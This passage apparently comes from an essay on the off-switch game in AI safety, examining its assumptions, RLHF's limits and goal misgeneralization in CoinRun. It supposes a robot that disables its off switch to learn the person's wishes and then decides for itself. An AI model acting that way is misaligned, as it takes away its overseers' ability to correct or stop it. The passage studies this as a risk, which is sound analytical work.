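Other assumptions are harder to meet. The game has only one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the person's wishes in another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. Making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants would give it a stronger reason to wait, but would also make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The most important assumption is that the robot already aims to do what is best for the person.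 Standard RLHF doesn't guarantee this, since it trains a model to get a high score from a reward model, and the agents in CoinRun show that a model can learn the wrong aim even when the reward is correct.

The value of the off switch also depends on the intentions of whoever controls it. The switch gives people a chance to stop a system that has misunderstood them, which would be valuable if Bostrom and Russell are right about the danger. But someone who had trained a model to write hate speech would see it working as intended and leave it on.
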